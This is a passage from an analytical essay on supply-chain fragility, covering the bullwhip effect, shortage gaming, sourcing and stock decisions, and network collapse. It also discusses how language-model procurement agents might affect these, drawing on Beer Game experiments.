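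In the second case, every stage knows that customers bought only 80 extra packs. The lead times add up instead of the ratios multiplying, so the formula for one stage applies with a total *L* of 16, and the ratio is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13.

Sharing the data still leaves a large swing. Each stage has its own lead time to cover, so each raises its target by 40 packs when the shared forecast goes up, and it must also fill the larger order from the stage below. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, the journal article on the same model, therefore concludes that sharing customer demand reduces the bullwhip effect without eliminating it. In practice the stages may also use different forecasting methods, which Lee and colleagues expect to cause further swings. They suggest letting one member of the chain forecast and order for the others, as Procter & Gamble did for Walmart's nappies.

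Averaging sales over a longer period can reduce order swings more than sharing data does. If all four stages average 26 weeks of sales instead of eight, the exact ratio falls from 83 to about 4 without sharing, and to 3 with it. But longer averaging also slows the response to real changes in demand, so a retailer that averages half a year of sales will spend months short of a product that has become popular.

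These multipliers depend heavily on the assumed demand. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, simulated a four-stage chip supply chain in which order variance at the top averaged 427 times the variance of customer demand, with the foundry alone contributing a factor of about ten. The severity differed 155-fold when the simulation used real chip sales instead of artificial demand. Arief also cites work showing that the variance ratio can be a poor guide to a supply chain's running costs. The model is better at showing which changes make order swings larger or smaller than at predicting their size in a particular industry.

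### Order batching

When buyers save up their orders, how much the supplier's daily orders vary depends on whether the buyers order on the same days. Lee and colleagues work out three cases. Suppose twenty shops each sell about 10 packs a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and each orders once every five days. The supplier ships an average of 200 packs a day in all three cases. If four shops order each day, the standard deviation of the orders it receives each day is 13 packs, the same as if every shop ordered daily. If the shops pick their days at random, it is 90. If they all order on the same day, it is 400, because the supplier gets orders for about 1,000 packs and then nothing for four days.

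Coinciding orders were common when companies planned monthly, and some manufacturers saw more than 70% of the month's orders arrive in the last week.

Agents should help reduce order swings by making orders cheaper to place, which favours smaller batches. In the standard formula, the cheapest batch size is proportional to the square root of the cost of placing an order. Lee and colleagues report that General Electric's electronic purchasing network cut that cost from $50 to $5, which by the formula makes the cheapest batch about a third as large.

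Order swings could persist for two reasons even when placing an order costs little. First, a full lorry costs far less per pack than a half-empty one, so an agent told to minimise total cost will wait until it can fill the lorry. A shop can avoid this by filling a lorry with small amounts of many products. Second, if many buyers use the same vendor's agent and leave it on the default schedule, their orders will all arrive on the same night. Daily orders would keep those peaks small, but weekly orders would recreate the worst of the three cases.

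### Price changes

When a supplier alternates between a normal and a low price, the buyer's cheapest policy is to restock to a high target in weeks when the price is low and to a low target in all other weeks. In an example by Lee and colleagues, the targets are 100 units and 30. The buyer fills up to 100 during a promotion, orders nothing until its stock falls below 30, then orders steadily until the next promotion. Its orders can swing this way even if customers buy the same amount every week. Surveys from the 1990s suggested that this kind of advance buying accounted for 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors.

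Buying ahead at a discount saves money as long as the discount exceeds the cost of holding the extra stock. If a pack costs $10 and holding it costs 5 cents a week, a 3% discount saves 30 cents and justifies buying up to six weeks ahead. A 1% discount justifies two weeks. A human buyer with hundreds of products may not bother with the 1%, but an agent can check every price every day and use every discount. If sellers also use software to change prices more often, orders will vary even more. I therefore expect a price-sensitive agent to strengthen this cause of order swings.

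Lee and colleagues, however, suspect that many companies overrate the savings from advance buying because their accounts leave out the costs of storage, handling and damage. An agent with the full costs in its objective might buy ahead less than a purchasing manager who earns a bonus for discounts. The supplier can also remove the incentive to stock up by charging one steady price, or by selling a large quantity at a discount and delivering it in regular instalments.

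### Shortage gaming

Lee and colleagues model shortage gaming with identical buyers and a supplier whose output is uncertain. If output falls short, the supplier divides it in proportion to orders. In equilibrium, no buyer can do better by changing only its own order. Lee and colleagues prove that the equilibrium order is never smaller than the order a buyer would place with unlimited supply, and is usually larger.

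Suppose, for example, that two carmakers each need exactly 100 chips. Each missing chip costs a carmaker $4, and each surplus chip costs it $1. There is a 50% chance that the supplier can fill any order. Otherwise, it has only 150 chips to divide between the two carmakers.

If both carmakers order 100 chips, each gets 75 in a shortage and has an expected cost of $50 (half of 25 × $4). If one orders 150 instead, its share in a shortage rises to 90. It is left with 50 surplus chips if supply is plentiful, but its expected cost still falls to $45. The other carmaker's share drops to 60 and its expected cost rises to $80, so it has reason to order more as well. They reach equilibrium when both order 150. Each still gets 75 chips in a shortage, and each has 50 too many when supply is plentiful. Their expected costs have risen from $50 to $75 each, and the supplier receives orders for 300 chips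 when the carmakers need 200.

The equilibrium depends heavily on how likely the carmakers think a shortage is. If both put the chance at 40% or less, neither inflates its order. At 50% each orders 150, and at 80% each orders 600. Easy cancellation also inflates orders. If a surplus chip costs a carmaker only 25 cents because it can cancel most of the excess, each orders 600 even when the chance of a shortage is 50%.

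A fast, cost-minimising agent seems more likely to worsen this cause than the other three. It reacts to rumours faster than a person and, if its objective is purely cost-based, has no reason to hold back to preserve good relations with the supplier. It can also place the same order with several suppliers, take the first delivery and cancel the rest, as computer makers did during the memory-chip scares of the 1980s. Wholesalers who expect rationing inflate their orders to the manufacturer, and retailers who expect the wholesalers to run short inflate theirs to the wholesalers. Shortages tend to come when demand is rising, so these inflated orders add to the increases from forecast updating.

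However, the result depends on how the supplier shares out stock. If it divides the 150 chips according to past sales, each carmaker gets 75 whatever it orders, and ordering more than 100 only risks a surplus. General Motors has long allocated scarce cars to its dealers in this way. Reliable information about the supplier's stock and capacity also discourages over-ordering when the shortage is imaginary, and agents could exchange it more easily than people do. In a real shortage, this information would only confirm that buyers must compete for limited stock.

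### The agent's own inconsistency

So far the buyer has always placed the same order in the same situation. A fixed reorder rule does this, but a language model may not. Long and colleagues therefore split the variance of an agent's orders into two parts:

order variance = variance inherited from demand + variance created by the agent

If the agent were run many times on each possible history of customer demand, its orders could be averaged for each history. The inherited part is the variance of those averages. The created part is how much the agent's orders scatter around the average when demand is identical in every run. For example, the agent might order an average of 90 packs after one history and 110 after another, with both histories equally likely and a standard deviation of 10 in each case. Each part then contributes a variance of 100. Knowing exactly which history will occur would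 not reduce the created part.

The created part also grows on its way up the chain. Suppose an agent sets its target 10 packs too high one week and correctly the next. It orders 10 packs too many, then 10 too few because its stock position is now too high. One error distorts two orders, so the variance of the agent's orders includes twice the variance of the errors in its targets. The supplier at the next stage can't distinguish these errors from real changes in demand. It forecasts from them, enlarges them and adds errors of its own. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for this growth in the differences between repeated runs, up the chain or over time.

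Better forecasting does little to reduce the variation that agents' own errors add to orders. If four stages use forecasts so smooth that their targets barely respond to sales, the variance of customer demand passes up the chain almost unchanged. But each stage still adds twice the variance of its own target errors, so orders at the top contain eight times that variance. If the forecasts instead give 2% weight to the latest week, and the target is four weeks' demand, the variance from customer demand grows by a factor of at least 1.9, and the stages add at least ten times the variance of one stage's errors. If those errors are as large as the swings in customer demand, most of the variation at the top comes from the agents themselves. When Long and colleagues held customer demand constant, language-model agents still varied their orders.

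Sharing sales data can keep the errors out of the upper stages' forecasts, but those stages still have to fill the erratic orders. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer could shrink the errors, though it would have to bring them close to zero at every stage to stop the accumulation.

People are inconsistent too, so this part of the variance is new only where a language model replaces a fixed rule. The formula assumes that errors at different stages are independent, but agents built on the same model may well make the same error in the same week.

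## The theory of supplier choice, thin stock and network fragility

Order swings cause harm while every plant is running, whereas the other two sources of fragility, supplier concentration and low stock, matter when a plant stops. A buyer that minimises its own costs often has good reason to buy from few suppliers and hold little stock.

### One buyer and two suppliers

Suppose a firm needs 1,000,000 units of a part over a 50-week year, or 20,000 a week. Supplier A charges $10.00 a unit and supplier B charges $10.30. In any year each supplier has a 5% chance of an outage that stops its deliveries for eight weeks. Each unit the firm goes without costs it $12.

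If the firm buys only from A, an outage leaves it 160,000 units short and costs it $1.92 million. With a 5% chance of an outage each year, the expected loss is $96,000 a year. The firm could buy half from B, which adds 30 cents to the price of 500,000 units, or $150,000 a year. If each supplier has enough spare capacity to cover for the other, splitting the order removes almost all of the expected loss, since both will rarely be down at once. But the firm would spend $150,000 to save about $96,000, so an agent that minimises expected cost buys only from A.

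Other firms also lose money when the part runs out. Customers may have to stop their own production, and makers of the other parts lose orders. Suppose this costs them $20 for each missing unit. The expected loss from relying on A is then about $256,000 a year, and splitting the purchase would leave all the firms together about $106,000 better off. But the buyer would be $54,000 worse off, so it stays with A, because its agent's calculation is correct for the buyer but omits the other firms' losses.

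The decision is fairly close. The firm itself would gain from splitting if B charged less than 19 cents extra, if the outage risk were above about 8% a year, or if a missing unit cost the firm more than $18.75. A contract that made the firm compensate the others for about a third of their loss would therefore change its choice.

The result also depends on splitting the order equally. If B would reserve enough capacity in return for a tenth of the order, protection would cost only $30,000, and even a pure cost minimiser would pay for it. With these numbers, the firm gains from giving B any share below 32%, as long as B can still cover for A. But B may not want to keep a production line ready for a customer that normally buys so little.

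### When a second supplier gives no protection

If B has no spare capacity, splitting the purchase does not change the expected loss. An outage at either supplier now costs the firm half as much, $960,000, but two suppliers can fail, so the expected loss is still 2 × 5% × $960,000 = $96,000. The firm exchanges a 5% chance of a large loss for a nearly 10% chance of a loss half the size. If a $1.92 million loss would bankrupt the firm, it might pay for that. An agent that minimises expected cost will not, although an objective such as conditional value at risk, which is based on the worst cases, would give some weight to the reduction in loss size.

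*On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies* (Tomlin, 2006) studies a similar choice between a cheap, unreliable supplier and a more expensive, reliable one. The reliable supplier may have "volume flexibility", the ability to raise its output when needed. Tomlin proves that if it has none, and the cheap supplier's capacity is unlimited, a firm that cares only about average cost will use a single strategy against disruptions instead of combining several. In that case, an agent that combined strategies "to be safe" would fail to minimise average cost.

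A shared sub-supplier also removes the protection of splitting orders. If A and B both buy the same resin from one chemical plant, a fire there stops both, and the $150,000 the firm spent on splitting is wasted. If such shared plants account for some of the outage risk, splitting can save only the remaining fraction of the $256,000. Once they account for about 41% of the risk, splitting is no longer worthwhile, even for all the firms together. An agent that compares quotations from A and B cannot detect this unless someone gives it data on their suppliers.

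The buyer can't simply order its suppliers to diversify. *Multi-Sourcing and Miscoordination in Supply Chain Networks* (Bimpikis, Fearing and Tahbaz-Salehi) finds that differences in production technology and financial constraints can lead suppliers to choose sources that suit them but not the firms further down the chain. In the model in *Disruption Risk and Optimal Sourcing in Multi-tier Supply Networks* (Ang, Iancu and Swinney, 2014), the buyer always prefers its direct suppliers to have fewer sub-suppliers in common, while the suppliers may prefer more. Penalties for failing to deliver reduce this conflict. When the suppliers share sub-suppliers, the buyer does better to rely less on extra stock and extra direct suppliers, and more on getting its suppliers to protect themselves.

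Using several suppliers can also tie a buyer more closely to its rivals. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) uses carmakers to explain the argument of Bimpikis and colleagues. If each carmaker uses several suppliers, rivals' supply networks overlap, and an industry-wide disruption becomes more likely. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each have an independent 1 in 20 chance of failing in a given year. If one carmaker buys only from A and another only from B, both run short in the same year only if both suppliers fail, a 1 in 400 chance. If each carmaker splits its purchases between A and B, and neither supplier has spare capacity, any outage leaves both short, and the chance rises to almost 1 in 10. Each shortage is only half as deep, but customers can no longer turn to the other carmaker.

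### Safety stock and outages

Stock is the other protection. Most firms calculate their safety stock from ordinary variation in demand. Suppose the firm's weekly demand averages 20,000 units with a standard deviation of 4,000, the lead time is four weeks (including the wait until the next order), and the firm wants a 95% chance of not running out before each delivery. If demand in one week is independent of demand in the next, the standard deviation over four weeks is 4,000 × √4 = 8,000. Covering 95% of cases takes 1.645 standard deviations:

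safety stock = 1.645 × 8,000 ≈ 13,000 units

That is two thirds of a week's demand, and the outage lasts eight weeks. Even a 99% target requires only about 18,600 units, still less than a week's demand. The formula includes the lead time but not the length of an outage.

Many of the improvements that companies want from procurement agents reduce this stock. If the lead time falls from four weeks to one, safety stock halves to about 6,600 units. If better forecasts cut the weekly error from 4,000 units to 3,000 with the lead time unchanged, it falls to about 9,900. In either case the firm still meets its 95% target in ordinary weeks, but A's factory would still take eight weeks to repair after a fire. Shorter lead times are useful, partly because they reduce order swings, but a firm that sets its stock by the formula will have less cover for an outage after each improvement.

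The firm could hold extra stock for outages. At an assumed holding cost of 10% a year, each extra unit costs $1 a year to keep. It has a 5% chance of saving the firm $12, an expected saving of 60 cents, so the firm keeps none. If the agent also counted the $20 that other firms lose, the expected saving would be $1.60. The same calculation applies to every unit up to 160,000, so the firm should hold either no outage stock or the full eight weeks' worth, depending on whose losses count. The full stock would cost $160,000 a year, slightly more than buying half from B.

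The length of the outage affects which protection is cheaper. Suppose A has a 10% chance of a four-week outage instead of a 5% chance of an eight-week one. The expected loss is still $96,000, but full cover now takes 80,000 units and costs $80,000 a year, so a cost-minimising firm would hold it. Splitting the purchase would still cost $150,000. Cost minimisers should therefore be well protected against short, frequent interruptions but poorly protected against long, rare ones.

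### Thin stock throughout a network

When a firm runs out of goods to sell, its customers have to use their own stock. Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, ask what happens if every firm keeps its stock low. In their model, each firm needs several inputs that spoil and have no substitutes, and random shocks hit each firm's productivity separately. Firms adjust their orders and output by simple rules, and prices play no part. A firm with a stock level of zero buys only what it needs for the next period, while a firm with a level of three could keep operating for four periods without deliveries.

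For shocks of a given size there is a critical stock level. Above it the economy keeps running, though total output fluctuates more than the individual shocks would suggest, and the fluctuations grow without limit as stocks approach the critical level. Below it, a large economy almost certainly collapses sooner or later, because one firm's shortage causes others faster than firms can rebuild their stocks. Just below the critical level the collapse takes a very long time to arrive. A company could therefore cut its stock too far, see nothing worse than some choppy years, and conclude that the cut was safe. (If the shocks are large enough, no amount of stock prevents a collapse.)

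Martin and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards the critical level because stock is expensive. They don't model that cost or the firms' choice, so the claim is not a result of their model. The model also assumes that inputs spoil and have no substitutes, which is harsher than conditions in most industries. Still, the mechanism fits the calculation above, in which a firm that ignores the others' $20 holds no outage stock.

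They also find that the collapse-prone region disappears if firms can quickly move their orders to enough alternative suppliers. This favours agents, because fast software could help firms switch quickly, provided that they have lined up the alternatives in advance. Even with fast switching, low stocks cause some extra fluctuation in output.

### How a network reaches an edge

The model by Elliott and colleagues, the source of the earlier definition of fragility, focuses on suppliers and leaves out stock. Each firm needs *m* custom-made inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. A supply link works with probability *x*, and *r* is the share of firms that can produce.

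A given supplier delivers only if it can produce and the link to it works, which has probability *xr*. All *n* suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ, so the firm obtains the input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ. It needs all *m* inputs. In a very deep network, a firm's suppliers are in the same position as the firm itself, so its own chance of producing must also equal *r*:

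*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

One solution is always *r* = 0, where no firm produces because no other firm does. If each firm needs two inputs and has two suppliers for each, dividing out the zero solution leaves 1/*x* = *u*(2 − *u*)², where *u* = *xr*. The right-hand side has a maximum of 32/27, at *u* = 2/3, so a productive solution exists only if *x* is at least 27/32, or about 0.844. At exactly that value 79% of firms can produce, but just below it none can.

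A real supply chain has a limited number of stages, so the table also gives the result for a firm ten stages from the raw materials. This comes from applying the right-hand side of the formula ten times, starting from *r* = 1.

| Reliability of each link (*x*) | Firms able to produce, ten stages | Firms able to produce, very deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 86% |
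| 0.84 | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% |

With ten stages, output collapses over a narrow range of reliability instead of at a single point. It falls slowly as reliability drops from 0.95 to 0.85, then almost to zero as reliability drops to 0.75. A planner who had seen only the first part of this decline would badly underestimate the second.

The critical reliability falls when firms have more suppliers for each input and rises when they need more inputs. A third supplier for every input lowers it from 0.844 to about 0.65, while a third input, with two suppliers for each, raises it to about 0.90. If firms need only one custom-made input, output still falls to zero as links become too unreliable, but gradually. There is also no sudden collapse if firms can buy everything on a perfect spot market, where they approach only suppliers that are able to produce. With *x* at 0.84,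 about 95% of firms would then be working. The model therefore suits inputs such as engines and custom chips much better than steel or sugar.

### Why firms stop near the edge

A firm has some control over its links. It can visit its suppliers, check odd instructions before they cause a mistake, or search harder for a second source. In the model, each firm decides how much to spend on raising its own *x*, knowing that it earns nothing if it can't produce.

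When suppliers are very reliable, a firm gains little from extra effort, since it needs only one working supplier for each input and will nearly always have one. Firms therefore economise, which lowers reliability and makes effort more valuable again. They stop economising when the private gain from more effort equals its cost, but near the edge the private gain is only a small part of the total gain.

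In the two-input example, suppose every link has a reliability of 0.85. A firm that raises its own links to 0.86 increases its chance of producing from 86.3% to 87.2%. If every firm does the same, the chance rises to 90.2%, because suppliers throughout the network also become more reliable. A firm acting alone therefore gains less than a quarter as much as it would if all firms acted. At a reliability of 0.95 the two gains are almost equal, so private incentives to improve reliability fall furthest short when the network is most fragile.

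Elliott and colleagues prove that, under a range of conditions, firms' own choices leave deep networks at a critical reliability, where any small general decline in reliability stops production. This happens when production is moderately profitable relative to the cost of maintaining links. If it is very profitable, firms invest enough to stay clear of that point, and if it is very unprofitable, they don't invest at all. A planner would never choose the critical point, because a little more reliability there brings an enormous gain at a limited cost. The proof requires at least three inputs, though numerical exercises suggest that two are enough.

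Firms can leave the network close to collapse even if they know that a shock may come, because each would rather have the others pay for protection. They also can't repair their links quickly after a shock. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that adjusting supply relationships takes several quarters.

### Spare capacity and interchangeable parts

The protection in the A and B example relied on B's spare capacity. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, explain why suppliers are likely to build too little of it. In their model, a few suppliers make similar but not identical inputs. Each supplier chooses its capacity before it knows demand and costs, and can later adjust only its other inputs, such as labour. Buyers can order in advance or wait and buy on the spot market.

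Extra capacity makes it cheaper to produce a given quantity later. If capacity and adjustable inputs matter equally in production, 10% more capacity lowers the cost of the last unit by about 9%. Suppliers set their spot price at a fixed mark-up over that cost, so if they all expand by 10%, the price also falls by about 9% and buyers get part of the saving. A supplier that builds too little can make up for its higher costs by charging more when goods are scarce.

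Suppose a spare production line would cost B $100,000 a year and save $130,000 in overtime and rushed materials, but $50,000 of the saving would reach buyers through lower prices. The line would bring B and its buyers a combined net gain of $30,000, but B would lose $20,000 on it. Capponi and colleagues prove that suppliers underinvest in this way even without rare disasters or risk aversion. Buyers could help by ordering in advance, but suppliers offer no discount for it, so buyers commit only to the lowest quantity they might need. The capacity shortfall is larger when firms rely more on the spot market, when inputs are harder to substitute and when there are fewer suppliers.

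This complicates the argument that agents will help by switching quickly. A spot market helps a firm find a supplier that is still working, as in the model of Elliott and colleagues. But if agents leave more buying to the spot market because searching has become easier, suppliers have less reason to build the spare capacity that the agents will later look for.

B must also make a part that fits. *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains* (Ferrari and Pesaresi, 2025) models suppliers that choose how closely to tailor their products. A more specialised part is worth more to the buyers that can use it, but fewer can. In the paper's example, when an electric carmaker can't find a compatible battery, the makers of its tyres and cameras lose sales too. Battery makers ignore those losses when they decide how specialised to be, which leads them to specialise too much. Specialisation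 also changes how many buyers are looking for a supplier, which pushes suppliers to specialise too little, but the first effect is stronger whenever the product needs several inputs. Parts then end up too specialised, and chains are more productive in normal times but slower to recover than they should be.

An input that is very hard to replace can therefore be more dangerous than one whose supplier fails more often, even if its own supplier rarely fails. An agent that ranks suppliers by their record of outages, without considering how long a replacement would take, would then protect the wrong part. Ferrari and Pesaresi find that compatibility standards generally help. In the example, a standard design that both A and B can make might be worth more than a long contract with either.

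### Where the theory is contested

In these models firms tend to protect themselves too little, but they still pay for reliability when the price is low enough. In the A and B example the firm refuses a second supplier at $150,000 and accepts one at $90,000. Trade data offer evidence of such behaviour. The economist Perello uses Chilean records to show that firms buy a larger share of their imports through intermediaries when supply is riskier, because intermediaries have more diversified and robust supply networks. Those firms were presumably paying for the service. A firm will pay for more protection if it bears more of the loss itself, for instance because its customers can claim damages or would leave for good.

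Capponi and colleagues list several forces that push towards more capacity. Some suppliers keep spare plant to discourage new competitors. Buyers and suppliers who dislike risk will pay more to avoid it, although their dislike of risk also raises the best level of protection. Powerful buyers may diversify and order early so that suppliers can't exploit a shortage. The model also leaves out stock, which could partly substitute for spare capacity.

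In *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains* (Grossman, Helpman and Sabal, 2023), a firm that makes itself more reliable benefits its immediate customers, which is a reason to subsidise investment in reliability. But the paper's ideal policy also subsidises purchases between firms, to offset suppliers' mark-ups. This second subsidy makes staying in production more profitable than it is worth to society, and if it is large enough, the government should tax investments in reliability by firms in the middle of the chain. The result assumes that the purchase subsidy is already in place, so it doesn't show that firms protect themselves too much today. It does show that the size of the gap between private and social benefit, and even the right policy, depends on what else is wrong in the market.

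Diversification also has costs beyond the 30 cents. The firm has to test and approve B, both suppliers lose some economies of scale, and perhaps neither would feel close enough to the firm to help it as Toyota's suppliers did after the Aisin fire. If these costs came to another $106,000 a year, all the firms together would be no better off with B. The $20 loss to other firms is also an assumption. Where customers can easily use another part, that loss might be close to zero, and the agent's choice of A would then be right for everyone.

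### What an agent changes

An agent applies the objective exactly as written, without the informal caution that can lead a human buyer to keep a second supplier. Buying only from A saves $54,000 a year in expected cost, about half a per cent of what the firm spends on the part. An optimising agent will therefore buy only from A, and will use a single supplier for every other part where doing so lowers expected cost.

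Human buyers may not exercise much of that caution in practice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing the Risk of Supply Chain Disruptions* reports that most managers know they should protect their supply chains, but comparatively few do. If a buyer would have chosen A anyway, replacing that buyer with an agent makes no difference.

Where buyers have kept second suppliers even though the cost calculation favours having one, the effect of removing them can be very uneven. In the example, a supplier is working 99.2% of the time. A hypothetical ten-stage network has links of that reliability, and each firm in it needs two inputs and starts with two suppliers for each. Agents then drop the second supplier for some of the inputs, chosen at random. The formula by Elliott and colleagues, adapted to a mixture of single and dual sourcing, gives the following results.

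| Inputs with only one supplier | Firms able to produce at a given time |
|---|---|
| None | almost 100% |
| 25% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 3% |

The first quarter of the cuts does almost no harm, so a company that tried the agent on a few parts would see only savings. The damage comes when many firms have done the same. The calculation assumes that firms hold no stock. Holding some would make these figures considerably less severe, but an agent with the same objective would cut stock too.

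An agent that learns the outage risk from past orders may not arrive at the $96,000 figure. With a 5% risk each year, there is a 77% chance that A has had no outage in the last five years. If A has had none and the agent relies on that record alone, it puts the expected loss at zero and counts the whole $150,000 as a saving. A human buyer with the same record can make the same mistake, though one who remembers a shutdown at another supplier may not. Software could do better than either by pooling records from thousands of suppliers, which would show that eight-week outages happen somewhere every year.

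The agent applies a higher shortage cost just as literally. If the firm raises the cost of a missing unit from $12 to $32, the agent will split the purchase the next time it runs, and will do the same for cheap parts that a busy buyer would never have looked at. The firm then pays $54,000 a year more than it has to, mostly for the benefit of others, so it is unlikely to choose $32 unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator gives it a reason.

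## Experiments in which agents place the orders

Researchers have had language models play the Beer Game many times, which tests whether software avoids the mistakes that Sterman blamed for order swings. The models often run the supply chain more cheaply than people do, but they tend to give too little weight to goods they have ordered but not yet received, and some place very different orders each time they play.

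### The Beer Game and how people play it

The supply chain has four firms: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each firm receives an order from its customer, ships what it can, and decides how many cases of beer to order from its supplier or, for the factory, how many to brew. Beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week and each case of backlog costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This rise is the only disturbance, and only the retailer sees it, because the players may not talk to one another.

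Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working-paper version of his 1989 article, analysed games played by students and business executives. He kept the 11 of 48 games that had reliable records, with 44 players in total. Each player had put $1 into a pot for the team with the lowest costs. The average team spent ten times as much as a simple ordering rule would have, though the rule used no more information than the players had. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the factory's largest weekly order averaged 32. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. Orders and stocks rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

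To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a formula to each one's orders:

order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × goods on order)

Here *α* is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and *β* is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account. The best value of *β* is 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 were above two-thirds.

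Suppose a retailer is 12 cases short of its target, beer takes four weeks to arrive, and the player tries to make up the whole shortfall every week. A player who counts goods on order adds 12 cases once, while one who forgets them adds 12 cases in each of the four weeks before the first 12 arrive, or 48 in all. Sterman compares forgetting goods on order to a hungry diner ordering another dinner every time the waiter walks past. A player who counts 34% of the goods on order (*β* = 0.34) adds about 29 cases over the four weeks.

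He also ran the game with the fitted formulas placing the orders instead of the people. The formulas reproduced the players' systematic mistakes without their random week-to-week changes, and costs fell by only about 5%. Following a bad ordering rule consistently therefore saves a buyer little, whether the buyer is a person or a program.

Uncertainty about demand doesn't explain the swings either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all the players how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes. Orders still varied more the closer a player was to the factory.

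### Rules learned by trial and error

Before language models, researchers used reinforcement learning to train software for the game. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 example that used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how well each possible order will turn out. The aim was to reduce the bullwhip effect, but training does not guarantee that. When Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained agents with two standard methods in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, both sets of agents amplified orders and gave too little weight to goods already on order. A simple rule that based its stock target on recent demand showed no statistically significant amplification. Each trained agent was scored on its own firm's profit, which did not include the trouble that erratic orders caused the supplier.

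### Language models against student teams

Long and colleagues report the largest gains over people. They put a separate copy of the same language model in charge of each firm and prompted it to minimise costs. Each week the model received its firm's stock, backlog, latest incoming order, last order placed and last delivery, and replied with the number of cases to order. Long and colleagues tested each model in 30 runs of 25 weeks with the usual customer demand, and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students playing in teams.

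| Who placed the orders | Average cost | Worst cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Student teams | $6,239 | $14,755 | 90% |

The student figures come from the 25-week totals that Long and colleagues list for the six teams they counted. They give the average as $6,739, but the six totals average $6,239. They left out a seventh team, whose costs came to almost $80,000.

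Long and colleagues report that Alibaba's small model Qwen-3 4B, with no special adjustment, incurred costs 77% lower than the student teams did, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% lower. The Qwen result is solid, since only one of the six student teams beat its average, and by less than $3.

The result for GPT-5 mini is weaker. The 33% comes from a 20-week version of the game, in which the model spent an average of $2,142 and eleven student teams spent an average of $3,207. Four teams that each spent more than $4,700 raised the student average. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the eleven did better than GPT-5 mini's average. Comparing averages is fair because disastrous games are a real cost, but the model's advantage comes from avoiding the worst human games, and a company with a competent planner might raise its costs by switching to it.

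Older models did much worse than the students. In the 20-week game, GPT-4o mini incurred more than twice the costs of the average student team, and Llama 3.3 70B nearly four times. Like Sterman's formulas, GPT-4o mini played badly in much the same way every time. The standard deviation of its costs was only 13% of the average, making it the most consistent of the models Long and colleagues compared.

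### Different orders in the same situation

The costs in the table vary even though the prompt, the rules and the customers were identical in all 30 runs of a model.

Agent bullwhip is the growth of such differences up the chain or over time. To measure it up the chain, Long and colleagues take a single week and use the ratio

variance of the supplier's order across runs ÷ variance of the buyer's order across runs

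and a value above 1 means that the disagreement between runs has increased.

The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variation between weeks of a single run, so an agent can show it without showing agent bullwhip, or the reverse. Suppose an agent orders nothing one week and 80 cases the next, and does so in the same weeks of every run. There is no agent bullwhip, and a supplier could learn the pattern. Another agent might order a steady six cases a week in one run and a steady ten in another. Its orders would be easy to supply in either run, but the supplier could not know beforehand which quantity to prepare for.

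With Qwen-3 4B, the cheapest of the three models, the variation in orders between runs grew both up the supply chain and over time. In week 15, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in all 30 runs, the wholesaler's differed noticeably, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also spread further apart as the weeks went by, even though the agents could see the results of their earlier orders.

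The pattern was the same when customers bought exactly four cases every week, which meant that all the variation came from the agents. The retailer's orders differed a little between runs, and orders differed much more closer to the factory and in later weeks.

The main danger for a company is that a trial reveals little about how reliable an agent is. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, and a manager who saw only a good run would have no warning of this. Whether people are more reliable is less clear. The student teams' costs varied more than any model's, but the teams were made up of different people with different abilities. To test consistency fairly, the same team would have to play the same game many times without remembering it, which only software can do.

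### Why majority votes did not help

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between runs by using the most common of 10 answers for each order, and then the most common of 100. The runs still differed widely, and extreme orders still occurred. Using the median answer gave similar results.

They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy. For example, it overreacts to backlogs or neglects goods on order. Taking a vote among its answers can't correct an error that most of them share. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because a shared error should produce the same wrong order in every run.

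Close votes may be part of the explanation. Suppose the model outputs "8 cases" 52% of the time and "12 cases" 48% of the time. If each vote uses ten answers, "12 cases" wins about 45% of the time. With 100 answers, it still wins about a third of the time, so two runs can easily order different amounts in the first week that matters.

Once two runs diverge, the agents face different stocks and backlogs, and voting on each later order does not bring the runs back together. An order-up-to rule with a fixed target would, because it corrects an excess order the following week, whereas an agent that overreacts makes the difference larger. Long and colleagues also found that retraining the model on simulated supply chains removed most of the differences between runs without any voting, which fits this explanation.

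### Experiments that find amplification

Jiang and colleagues designed their experiment to make it easy for agents to order steadily. Customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases a week, but its distribution never changed. The agents used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. Each combination of agents played 32 games of 20 weeks each.

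In every combination, orders varied more the closer they were to the factory. Jiang and colleagues report that order variance rose by 74% to 82% when all four agents used the same model. If that is the rise from each firm to the next, the variance at the factory is five to six times that at the retailer, which is close to what Sterman found. The effect is much milder if the figure covers the whole chain.

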